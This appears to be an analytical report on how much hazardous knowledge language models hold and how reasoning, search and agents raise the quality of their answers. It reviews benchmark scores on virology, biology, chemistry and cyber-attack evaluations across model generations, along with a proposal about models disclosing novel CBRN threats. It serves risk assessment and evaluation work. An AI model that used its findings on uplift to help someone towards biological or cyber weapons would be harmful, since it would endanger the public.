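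At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. A model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, can hold 17.5 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even 1.75 gigabytes exceeds the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. They count only the facts, which a model can store in far less space than the wording.

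Estimates of how many bits a model can store per parameter vary with the method. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 20 million parameters on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can only memorise them. They found about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter in another experiment with random data. In both experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, as it did for the biographies.

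| Measurement | Bits per parameter | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 3.15 GB | 31.5 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 1.75 GB | 17.5 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 100 times | 1 | 0.88 GB | 8.8 GB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.78 | 0.69 GB | 6.9 GB |

These figures are upper limits, because they come from small models trained repeatedly on almost nothing but the material to be memorised. A real model trains on a huge amount of text that is useless for any given purpose, and its parameters also have to support grammar, programming and reasoning. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of junk text with one part of useful biographies, capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model would hold about 44 megabytes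 of useful facts. For facts seen 1,000 times, capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3, so junk text mainly reduces capacity for facts that are already fairly rare. Marking the useful text with a special label, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, cut the 20-fold loss to twofold.

A capacity ceiling also doesn't indicate which facts a model has stored. Ten thousand specialised facts of 50 bits each would take up about 63 kilobytes, a negligible part of a 1.75-gigabyte capacity. Almost any modern model therefore has room for the specialised facts of one dangerous subject. Small models lack them because they compete for capacity with everything else in the training text, most of which appears more often.

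### What the training data decide

The scaling-law formula predicts how far the average error will fall, and the training data largely determine which abilities improve as it falls. The main evidence comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which compared over 6,000 model snapshots, including two very different designs, Llama and Mamba, trained on several collections of text. For each snapshot, the paper plotted the loss on general text against the loss on the correct answers to test questions. Snapshots trained on the same data fell on nearly the same curve, whatever the model's size or design. Changing the data moved the curve substantially.

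Lourie and colleagues largely assume this result in their small-scale experiments, though they confirmed on a few tasks, such as easy school science questions, that two designs with equal loss scored about the same. They also state that loss is no longer a reliable measure of ability once the training data change, so their method can compare model designs but not training texts.

The tests in both papers covered common sense and general knowledge, and the models that Mayilvahanan's team trained had only about 420 million parameters. But the conclusion should apply even more strongly to specialised facts, because adding a few thousand papers hardly affects the average error but could multiply the number of times a particular detail appears in the training data. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ a great deal in what they hold about virology. A developer could expand that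 knowledge without enlarging the model by adding scientific papers or repeating them more often, or reduce it by removing hazardous texts before training. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer has done either, because developers of closed models rarely publish their training data. Kandpal's team had to estimate the document counts for GPT-3 from a public collection that they assumed was similar.

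### Tests on current models

BLOOM and the models in the biography experiments are old or tiny, so the pattern needs checking in newer ones. In 2026 Smith's team asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from those with fewer than 50 papers to those with millions. An automated checker then looked up each reference to see if it existed and had the right author, title and year. Across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, model size and the number of papers on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in the quality of the references. Within individual model families, they explained 74% to 94%.

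In the same study, which rated quality from 0 to 1, a Llama model ten times as large scored about 0.22 higher, and scores were about 0.08 higher on topics with ten times as many papers. At those rates, a model would have to be roughly 2.3 times as large to reach the same quality on a topic with a tenth of the literature. The scores probably overstate what the models know about narrow topics, because the models could choose which references to list and would tend to pick the famous ones.

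*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The hard ones include when a little-known museum opened and what an obscure computer scientist works on. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Li, the sole author, works at the company Pine AI. He used particular models to set the difficulty levels, so the pattern of larger models answering harder questions is partly built in, but this doesn't explain the overall rise in scores as easily.

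On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that require reasoning, models of a fixed size improved by about 2 points a month. On Li's questions, which test obscure facts, the estimated gain was only 0.13 points a month, which could be chance, and the data rule out more than about 4 points a year. Better training methods have thus made models of a given size much better at reasoning without adding much to their store of obscure facts. This also counts against the idea that better-chosen training text has been widening general recall, though gains from a developer concentrating on biology papers would not show up in questions about museums and bridges.

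Models have more trouble recalling details about a subject than identifying it, because each detail has to appear often enough in the training data in its own right. For obscure institutions and places, models gave the correct name 30% of the time and the correct founding or opening year 26% of the time. For prominent ones, the figures were 73% and 47%. Nearly all documents that mention a famous bridge give its name, but few give the year it opened.

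### Which dangerous facts a larger model can recall

None of these experiments used hazardous facts, so applying their results to dangerous information is an inference. It is a reasonable one, since the training algorithm handles a sentence about a toxin the same way as a sentence about a museum. But the two kinds of sentence differ in how often they appear in the training text, which outsiders don't know, and in what the developer does about them.

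On this reasoning, a new generation recalls no more textbook facts than the last, because small models already know them. The gain should come in specialised published facts that appear in perhaps dozens or thousands of documents. Models would still fail to recall most facts found in only one or two obscure papers. In Li's test, even the best models correctly answered only about 22% to 28% of the questions in the rarest group, some of them by lucky guesses. Publicity can make a fact easier for models to recall. Researchers behind a very popular software tool, or with their own Wikipedia page, were recognised at least 86% of the time, however few citations they had. If journalists and bloggers keep repeating a dangerous detail, smaller models should learn it too.

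No model, whatever its size, can recall unpublished or classified facts that are absent from its training text. A classified report may be in that text, however, if it leaked and spread across the web. Tricks that a technician never wrote down are also out of reach, although the Virology Capabilities Test suggested that more laboratory know-how may be scattered through the literature than people assumed. A developer could also train a model on private records, and the model could then recall facts from them.

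A more serious objection is that a model can work out answers it hasn't stored. Morris and colleagues point out that a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum before, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model had stored it. A good enough reasoner could also work out some secrets from published science, though not arbitrary ones such as a name or a date. The limit is therefore firm for recall but much weaker for anything that follows from public information, and there it weakens further as reasoning improves.

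A model that doesn't know a fact may still give an answer. In Li's test, between 37% and 47% of answers about founding years were wrong, compared with less than 1% of answers about capitals, because a model can answer with any plausible number. Numerical details that a model has barely learned are therefore likely to be both wrong and convincing.

### Checking the prediction on each generation

How much a new generation adds should depend mainly on how much larger it is. With ten times the compute, a model can be about 3.2 times larger, which adds 8 points on Li's slope. Many releases are no larger than the model before them. GPT-4 scored 68.6% on Li's test, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% about three years later. Li would expect about that gain from a model seven or eight times as large. In between, GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4, and the versions from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5. The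 range of facts models hold has grown far more slowly and unevenly than the capability indices.

Refusals make models' scores harder to compare. Claude Opus's score rose from 51.1% for version 4 to 73.5% for version 4.6, then fell to 61.9% for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop mainly to the later versions refusing to answer more often, which he scores the same as a wrong answer. Testers have to count refusals separately to measure how many facts a model holds.

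A developer could test the prediction without any hazardous material. It would write questions about a harmless specialised subject, such as the diseases of garden plants, and group them by how many training documents contain the answer. It would then test models of several sizes, trained on the same text, with web search switched off. Accuracy should rise first for the common facts and only in larger models for the rare ones. Outsiders could run a rougher version of the test on open-weight models, using the number of published papers in place of document counts.

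Researchers can test models on facts first published after the training text was collected, using them as stand-ins for secrets. If recall is all that matters, models of every size should do no better on these facts than an informed guess. If larger models did clearly better, they would be working the answers out, and keeping a fact unpublished would protect it less than the capacity experiments suggest. Researchers can also compare models on rare published facts. If a small new model beat a much larger old one, model size would be a poor guide to the range of specialised facts a model holds, and forecasters would need to know what was in the training text.

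## How reasoning and tools change the quality of answers

Models of a given size give much better answers than they did a few years ago, though their recall of obscure facts has barely improved. Developers have added training on problems with checkable answers, more computing time per answer, web search, and the ability to run software. These additions let a model combine information from scattered sources, find out why something failed, and fit its advice to the user's situation. Confident mistakes have been harder to remove, and they do the most damage to beginners, who can't spot them.

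### Training on problems with checkable answers

Most text on the internet shows finished solutions, so a model that only imitates it gets little practice at finding them. Reinforcement learning provides that practice. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as how many ways eight people can sit at a round table (5,040, if turning the whole table doesn't count as a new arrangement). The model writes many attempts, each with its working and a final answer. Most might give 40,320 because they count every rotation separately. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in the correct attempts more likely.

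After training on many thousands of problems, the model more often tries a small case first, checks a result, or abandons an approach that isn't working. The problems contain few new facts, which is consistent with the small gains in factual recall.

The training helps most when an answer follows from facts the model already has. One example is the student whose pigment strip showed a single green smear. A model that relies on recall can list the usual causes, but a reasoning model can also work out what each would look like. A spot that is too heavy tends to leave a streak from the starting line upwards, while the wrong solvent may carry all the pigments to the top together. The reasoning model's reply can therefore include a question about where the smear begins, which a list of causes wouldn't have prompted.

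No program can check a diagnosis like this one, so developers depend on skills learned in mathematics and programming carrying over to laboratory work. These skills probably do carry over to some extent, since leading models outscore virologists on written troubleshooting questions, though the breadth of their training text may explain part of that advantage.

### More computing time per answer

Each intermediate step a reasoning model writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next step. The model can therefore use early results later, much as people use scratch paper. Many products let the user choose how long the model spends reasoning. The extra time adds no new information, so it should help the model solve problems but not recall facts.

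*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning improves accuracy, using three sets of factual questions and 14 reasoning models without web access. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 3 to 5 percentage points from the low to the medium setting, then did not improve further at the high setting. Some reasoning can still be better than none, but adding more soon stopped helping.

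Longer reasoning often made models more likely to answer without giving them more knowledge. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. With gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at the lower reasoning setting. In one case, its reasoning moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" with no new evidence, and the date was wrong. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with longer reasoning, but 93% of the errors it avoided on SimpleQA were on questions it declined to answer.

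Zhao and colleagues use information theory to explain the result. A trained model holds a fixed amount of information about an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, and calculation can't add to it. If the model holds none, its guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, however long it calculates. The argument doesn't cover facts that the model can work out from others.

### Web search

Search can supply a fact that the model never stored. The model writes a query, and a program sends it to a search engine and adds text from the resulting pages to the model's input. The model can then write a better query based on what it has read. With search, the model can use a fact from a single obscure paper, if the search engine finds it, instead of needing the fact to appear in hundreds of training documents.

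A model asked how much chlorophyll spinach loses in a freezer might find five studies, notice that two report results per gram of fresh leaf and three per gram of dried leaf, and convert them to a common measure. A person could do the same in an afternoon if they knew the difference mattered.

Search also reduces errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) lists search and other tools among the effective remedies for hallucination, though even the best models still hallucinate. A model can choose an unreliable source or misread what it finds, and a search engine can't find information that isn't online. Many published error rates, including those from Zhao's team, come from tests without web access, so they may overstate how often the finished product is wrong.

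### Agents that run software

An agent is a model connected to software that runs its commands and returns the output, which the model uses to write the next command. If a program fails to start, the agent receives the error message and can try something else. It can also inspect the user's own files. Suppose the spinach student has recorded how far each pigment travelled, with one column in millimetres and the rest in centimetres. In a chat, the student would have to notice the problem and mention it. An agent that opens the spreadsheet can find the problem itself and fit its advice to what the student did.

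Agents are quickly getting better at operating computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

In biology, agents could matter because much specialised research software is hard to use without training. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, examined whether agents could take over the early steps of using such software. They asked seven agents which program suits a given job, stating some questions plainly and setting others in a realistic research scenario. They also ran two case studies in which the agents had to operate a program that the researchers had already installed.

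Many agents scored close to 80% on the plain questions. Scores on the scenario questions mostly fell between 30% and 70%. This was partly because some models refused more of them, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. In the case studies, agents could often operate the programs, but few did so every time. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents can handle initial interactions with such software, which could lower the expertise a user needs.

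Two of their observations complicate that conclusion. Extra biological detail in the instructions didn't reliably improve the results, so an expert who writes a fuller request may gain little. But many attempts followed a sensible plan and failed because of a single mistake. The agents worked from one instruction with no further help, and the researchers think it plausible that small corrections along the way would make them much more reliable. If so, a user who could recognise the mistake would get far more from the same agent than one who couldn't. The study was done entirely on computers, and nobody tested in a laboratory whether the results would work.

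### From explaining a known threat to revealing a new one

So far the user has known what to ask about. A better reasoner might also draw attention to a danger that the user had never considered. The biologist Kevin Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, suggests that models approach this point in stages (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). For any particular threat that is not yet public:

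1. The model can't reason correctly about the threat, even when an expert who knows of it asks the questions.
2. The model reasons correctly when such an expert guides it.
3. The model can reveal the threat to an expert who didn't know of it.
4. The model can reveal the threat to someone with no relevant skill.

Esvelt had a rare chance to test this in 2024, because he had co-written a soon-to-be-public report on a biological threat. He gave 12 people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew of the report, an hour to work on questions it answered. Ten used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the web, and two used the web alone. The group with the model averaged 28.5 points out of 100 and the other group averaged 43.5, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. An old magazine article on a related subject scored 36 on the same marking scheme.

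With only two people in the comparison group, the trial could hardly have detected any realistic effect, so its null result is weak evidence about whether the model helped. Esvelt's own comparison of two models is more suggestive. When he questioned Sonnet, trying not to reveal anything, its summary scored about 80, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 5 under the same treatment. Most participants had accepted Sonnet's mistaken first claims, whereas Esvelt kept questioning it. He places Haiku at stage 1 and Sonnet at stage 2, and has no example of a model at stage 3 or 4.

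This is thin evidence for a general sequence, since it comes from one threat and two models. Esvelt concedes that his questions may have contained hints, and Sonnet itself graded the answers. He also expects the stages to blur together and thinks a model could move from stage 1 to stage 3 in a single generation. If models usually pass through stage 2 before stage 3, people who know of an unpublished threat could test each new model and give developers some warning, though that warning might never come if models often skip stage 2.

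Reasoning models might move towards stage 3 by correcting the kind of early mistake that misled Esvelt's participants. But Zhao's team found that longer reasoning can reinforce a wrong first guess with invented details. Esvelt's experiment predates most reasoning models, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

### Whether newer models make fewer errors

On short factual questions, newer models make fewer errors, largely because they decline to answer more often. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests this with *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 questions on 42 professional and academic topics. The net score, which ranges from −100 to 100, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. In November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini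 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best score reached 33 by April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, and GPT-6 Astra raised it to 44 in September.

The hallucination rate shows how much of this comes from declining to answer. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 92%, so when it lacked the answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra's rate at 51%, while Astra's accuracy rose by only 4 points.

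Models were late in learning to say "I don't know" because developers had little reason to train them to do so. On most benchmarks, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that doesn't. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), o4-mini declined 1% of the SimpleQA questions and scored slightly higher than GPT-5's smaller reasoning model, which declined 52%.

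Declining too often makes a model less useful. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares two small models that gave the same number of good descriptions of people, places and things. One hallucinated on 30% of the questions and the other on 59%, because the first declined more readily. But GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. The best current models balance answering and declining differently. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that leaves out questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score of 46 means that it was wrong on 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on fewer than 5%. So about 93% of Carbon's definite answers were right, compared with 76% of Fable's.

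Other kinds of error have fallen less. Programmers use ready-made packages of code, and models sometimes recommend ones that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that five recent models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in an earlier study, had a rate of 3.6% in 2024. Error rates can also rise temporarily. Aigazine reported that in OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT-style conversations, the share of false claims rose from 1.1% for GPT-5 to 1.5% for GPT-5.1, then fell to 0.8% for GPT-5.2.

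The strongest evidence against steady improvement concerns practical advice. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 450 reworded Reddit questions about digital privacy, safety and security, from people who, for example, had lost access to an account or suspected that an abusive partner was tracking them. For each question, experts listed what a good answer should include and avoid, and gave each item one to five points. Eighteen models answered every question five times, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked all the answers. Its marks agreed closely with the experts' on facts and less closely on tone.

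The models averaged 82%. In most families, a newer version of the same size scored between 3 points lower and 2 points higher than the older one. Grok 4.20 was worse than Grok 4 and repeated more common misconceptions. Only Qwen improved substantially, by 16 points, and much of that gain came from better delivery, such as clearer and shorter answers. GPT-5 scored highest, at 87%, ahead of the later GPT-5.3. Larger models did little better than smaller ones from the same developer.

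Some answers were dangerous despite the average score, and 14% of all responses scored below 65%. When asked how to remove spyware from a phone, most models gave the technical steps but didn't mention that removing it suddenly can provoke a violent partner. Many also missed how a user's earlier actions changed the problem. For example, a user locked out of a shopping account mentioned having just made four new ones, but most responses didn't explain that new accounts can look suspicious and make recovery harder.

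*HelpBench* includes no model as recent as Astra, and because every question had to be answerable in one reply, a model couldn't earn points for asking a good question back. The study hadn't yet passed peer review when Help Net Security covered it in *LLM security advice looks solid until you check the hard cases*. Still, *HelpBench* tests whether a model notices what matters in someone's situation and says so, which short factual questions don't test. Declining to answer would lose most of the points, whereas on AA-Omniscience a model improves its net score by declining when it lacks a fact. The evidence that newer models hold back more wrong facts is therefore much better than the evidence that they give better advice.

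### Why a confident wrong answer matters more to a novice

One *HelpBench* question concerned a plan to protect a file by copying it into an encrypted vault. Most models' answers supported using the vault but didn't mention that the original file would stay on the disk. A security specialist would notice the omission at once, but a novice would leave the original there and believe the file was safe.

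Novices also tend to ask questions in ways that produce more errors. *PhantomBench* (2026) covers what happens when people ask models about things that don't exist. Asked whether such a thing existed, the six main models wrongly said yes 16% of the time. Asked what it meant, they invented a meaning 33% of the time. An expert who meets an unfamiliar term may doubt it, while a novice is more likely to assume it is real and ask for an explanation. (These were mostly small, older models, and their rates varied from 7% to 73%.)

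Errors also add up over a long task. Suppose someone restoring an old motorcycle needs 20 correct answers, and any wrong answer they act on ruins the result. The novice notices no errors, while the expert notices four out of five and corrects them. The chances of success are then:

| Wrong answers | Novice succeeds | Expert succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0.4% | 37% |
| 7% | 23% | 75% |
| 1% | 82% | 96% |

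The top two rows use the shares of wrong answers calculated above for Fable and Carbon, although those come from deliberately hard questions. From the top row to the bottom, the expert's chance rises about 2.6-fold and the novice's about 200-fold. A better model mainly helps people who could already have managed while errors are common, but it can help beginners much more once errors become rare. Real tasks are more forgiving, because many mistakes do little harm and people can try again.

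An answer of "I don't know" also helps a novice more than an expert, because a novice can't spot a wrong answer but can try to find a missing one elsewhere. An expert who checks every answer might prefer Fable, which gets more questions right, while a novice would usually be safer with Carbon. Repeating a question can also expose a guess. When OpenAI's researchers repeatedly asked a chatbot for the birthday of one of the researchers, it gave three different dates. But checking with a second model doesn't help if it makes the same mistake, and on 7% of the *HelpBench* questions all 18 models averaged below 65%.

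A low average error rate therefore isn't enough to close the gap between novices and experts. The remaining errors would also have to be rare on the specialised details where models are weakest, or be detectable before they do damage. Errors on a computer are often detectable early. For example, a command that uses an invented package name fails within seconds, and an agent can correct it. In a laboratory, a novice may learn of a wrong answer only weeks later, when the experiment fails, and the failure may not show which of the 20 answers was wrong.

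## What tests of hazardous knowledge show from one generation to the next

Testers can measure how much models know about dangerous subjects, and how quickly that is changing, by asking each new model the same specialist questions. In 2024 or 2025, leading models overtook the average specialist on several of the best-known biology and chemistry tests. Scores have mostly kept rising since then, though much more slowly in virology than in computer security.

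### How testers build and score a test

The Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is the test developers cite most. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote its 322 questions and reviewed one another's work. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and offers four to ten statements about it. The questions are meant to test practical knowledge that is hard to find by searching the web. They focus on methods with both peaceful and harmful uses but leave out openly hazardous material. A high score therefore shows knowledge close to weapons work, but any conclusion about actual misuse is an inference.

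A model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies an open-weight model, writes the rule as a formula:

Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

- N is the number of questions.
- Sᵢ is the set of true statements in question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model picked.
- The bracket counts as 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise.

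Guessing adds very little to a score, because someone who ticked statements at random would get a four-statement question right about one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in 1,000.

The rule also makes human experts look worse than they are. The 36 virologists, who were allowed to use the web, averaged 22.1%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8%. If every question had seven statements and each was judged independently, the virologists would have judged 81% of the individual statements correctly and GPT-6 Astra 92%. That is still a big difference, since the model would have made well under half as many mistakes, but it is less startling than the difference between 22% and 58%.

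Testers also disagree about who counts as an expert and which expert a model has to beat. For the virology test, OpenAI compares its models with roughly the 80th percentile of the virologists, which is 31%, rather than with the average. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set its baselines with people who have doctorates in biology or chemistry, or equivalent experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that policy background may know a lot about the subject and still be poor at working out why an experiment failed. A claim that a model is "above expert level" can therefore mean different things on different tests.

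Open-ended questions need a grader as well as an answer key. World-Class Biology, another SecureBio test, has 96 questions that require rare specialist knowledge. For each one, experts listed what a good answer must contain and which scientific errors would invalidate it. When Reflection AI ran the test, three language models graded each answer against that list by majority vote. AISI also uses models as graders and describes checking their quality as a major part of its work on methods. Open-ended questions are closer to what a real user would ask, but their scores depend on the graders' judgement as well as the tested model's knowledge.

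### Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test

This test provides the longest public series of scores for a single hazardous subject. The series combines SecureBio's own results with two scores from TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks the test because several developers use it.

| Release | Model | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | 35% | TakeoverBench |
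| April 2025 | o3 | 43.8% | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | TakeoverBench |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.8% | SecureBio, in OpenAI's system card |

In 2025, o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities. A year later, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who took the test. Among the models SecureBio had tested, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. Comparing the leading models with experts therefore no longer helps to tell those models apart, although the best one still fails more than 40% of the questions.

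Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The gain from Sol to Astra amounts to about 12 of the test's 322 questions. Astra scored 55.8% in OpenAI's own run of the test, two points lower than in SecureBio's, partly because SecureBio left out the questions that Astra refused to answer.

Scores on different versions of the test don't compare well either. SecureBio issued a second version in July 2026 with 279 questions, on which Astra scored 57.7%. Reflection AI ran 13 open-weight models on only the 107 questions in that version that have no images. The best of them, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, and experts averaged 21.1%. GLM-5.2 didn't have to interpret the images that the other 172 questions depend on, so its score isn't directly comparable with Astra's.

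### Whether virology lags behind the general trend

Progress on the virology questions seems to have slowed while general progress sped up. The best score in the table rose by nearly 9 points in the four months from o1 to o3, then by 14 points in the almost 17 months from o3 to Astra, or about 10 points a year. Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general capability, increased from less than 12 points a year in the months before GPT-5 to about 16 after it. Points on the two scales aren't equivalent, so it is more useful to compare the directions of change than the amounts.

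The slowdown doesn't depend on the harsh scoring rule. If each question is treated as seven independent statements, o1 would have misjudged about 14% of statements, o3 about 11% and Astra about 7.5%. The share of mistakes fell by a fifth in four months, then by a third in almost 17 months. However, the earlier pace is based on only two models, and it wasn't typical if o3 happened to be unusually good at virology.

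SecureBio's three related tests provide another measure of the most recent models. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with organisms that worry biosecurity experts. Both use the same scoring rule as the virology test. For the related tests, SecureBio sets the expert reference scores above the median or mean score of its experts.

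| Test | Experts | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 22.1% | 52.0% | about 54% | 57.8% |
| Molecular biology | 33% | 56.2% | about 60% | not reported |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 64.7% | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 53.2% | 67.6% | 61.6% |

Astra is a large step up from Sol in general ability, yet it scored about four points higher on virology, the same on human pathogens, and six points lower on World-Class Biology. The drop may not mean much, because scores on this test can change by about six points without a new generation. SecureBio measured 53.2% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, but its report on Sol puts Sol about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5, which implies a GPT-5.5 score of about 59%. A different version or a different test set-up could explain the gap.

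Biology scores may lag because the questions test specialised facts, which models have been slow to learn, and because developers have concentrated reinforcement learning on subjects where a computer can check the result. Any mistakes in the answer keys would also lower the highest achievable score. The first two explanations seem more likely, because they would also explain why models have improved faster in computer security, where rare facts matter less and a computer can check nearly every attempt.

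SecureBio now publishes a dashboard of its scores, covering nine companies and more than three years. It includes a Bio Capabilities Index built by the same method as Epoch AI's general index, so outsiders can compare progress in biology with general progress more directly than they could with a single test.

### AISI's chemistry and biology tests

AISI has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023, many of them with questions it wrote and keeps private. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to October of that year. The two main question sets, in biology and chemistry, each contain over 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

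In 2022, the best models scored about 40% below the experts in biology. Models overtook the experts at the start of 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored about 60% above them, answering roughly 61% of the questions correctly. In chemistry, models scored lower relative to the experts but were catching up quickly.

AISI also asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Model graders scored each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 meant that it lacked something essential. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI then had a selection tested in a real laboratory, which confirmed that they could work. The laboratory test is a useful check because a model grader might give high scores to instructions that merely look professional. It doesn't show that a beginner could follow the protocols, a question AISI has studied separately in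 trials with novices.

On written troubleshooting questions, the experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model that AISI tested did so. The best model's score was almost 90% higher than the experts'. Models first beat the experts at troubleshooting from photographs about a year later, in mid-2025. AISI based the photograph questions on problems a novice meets at the bench, such as reading an instrument or recognising contamination. The experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three photograph tasks.

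Photographs ease one of the limits on what a novice can get from a model, because the model may notice details the novice missed. The student who never noticed that the pigment strip was damp couldn't have mentioned it, but a model might see it in a picture if the student thought to take one.

### Where models still trail experts

The clearest case is ProtocolQA, a test built by the research organisation FutureHouse. It takes published laboratory protocols, introduces serious errors, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI turned 108 of the multiple-choice questions into harder, open-ended ones and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. The scientists' 80th-percentile score was 54%. Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% if its refusals count as correct.

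The comparison is with a strong expert, so Astra may well match an average one. The result is still odd, because Astra beat the same kind of expert on TroubleshootingBench, which should have been harder. For that test, OpenAI asked scientists to write down 52 procedures that they had used and that aren't available online, with three questions on each. Astra scored 48.4%, against 36.4% for the 80th percentile of 12 experts. If models did well mainly by remembering published protocols, Astra should have done better against experts on the other test than on this one. Different experts and different questions may explain some of this, and the baselines are uncertain because the groups had only 12 and 19 people.

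Models also struggle to predict unpublished experimental results. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model sees measurements for about half of 411 variants of a well-studied human protein and has to predict how well the others work. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, Sol scored 0.30 and Astra 0.40. In another test, on virus shells used in gene therapy, they scored 0.529 and 0.528 respectively. OpenAI had set warning levels of about 0.6 for both tests. Those levels come from the judgement of staff and outside specialists, so they don't show how well a human expert would do.

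Completing a whole task is harder than answering questions about its parts. AISI asked models to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that laboratories use routinely. Models using search and other tools could find the right components online, but they had trouble assembling them into a complete design and sometimes put them in the wrong order.

### Computer security, where the whole task fits in a test

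A biology test can cover only some of the knowledge someone would need, because the rest of the work happens in a laboratory. In computer security, testers can build a target system, have the model attack it, and use a program to check whether the attack succeeded. The score then measures whether the model can carry out an attack, though on a target that is simpler and less well defended than many real ones.

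Progress on these tests has been fast. AISI sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. Models completed fewer than 9% of the apprentice-level tasks in late 2023, and the best models completed about half by late 2025. In 2025, a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. Such tasks typically require over ten years of experience. AISI also tracks how quickly the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles. For tasks that models complete half the time, its upper estimate was roughly eight months. In 2026, it estimated 4.2 months for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the tasks but shouldn't much change how quickly their length doubles, so progress probably sped up.

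Long sequences were harder for models. AISI built a simulated network with nine stages and reported results for the first three. Models succeeded mostly on the easiest stage, and scores on the other two remained low. Folkerts and colleagues have since tested models on a simulated company network with 32 steps. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, call this test the best public stand-in for the ability to carry out a long attack without help, though not a direct estimate of success in real crime. They used such evidence to make a rough estimate of the harm a model could add, and they acknowledge that it is uncertain. They tried to do the same for biology but found the public evidence too limited to support a number.

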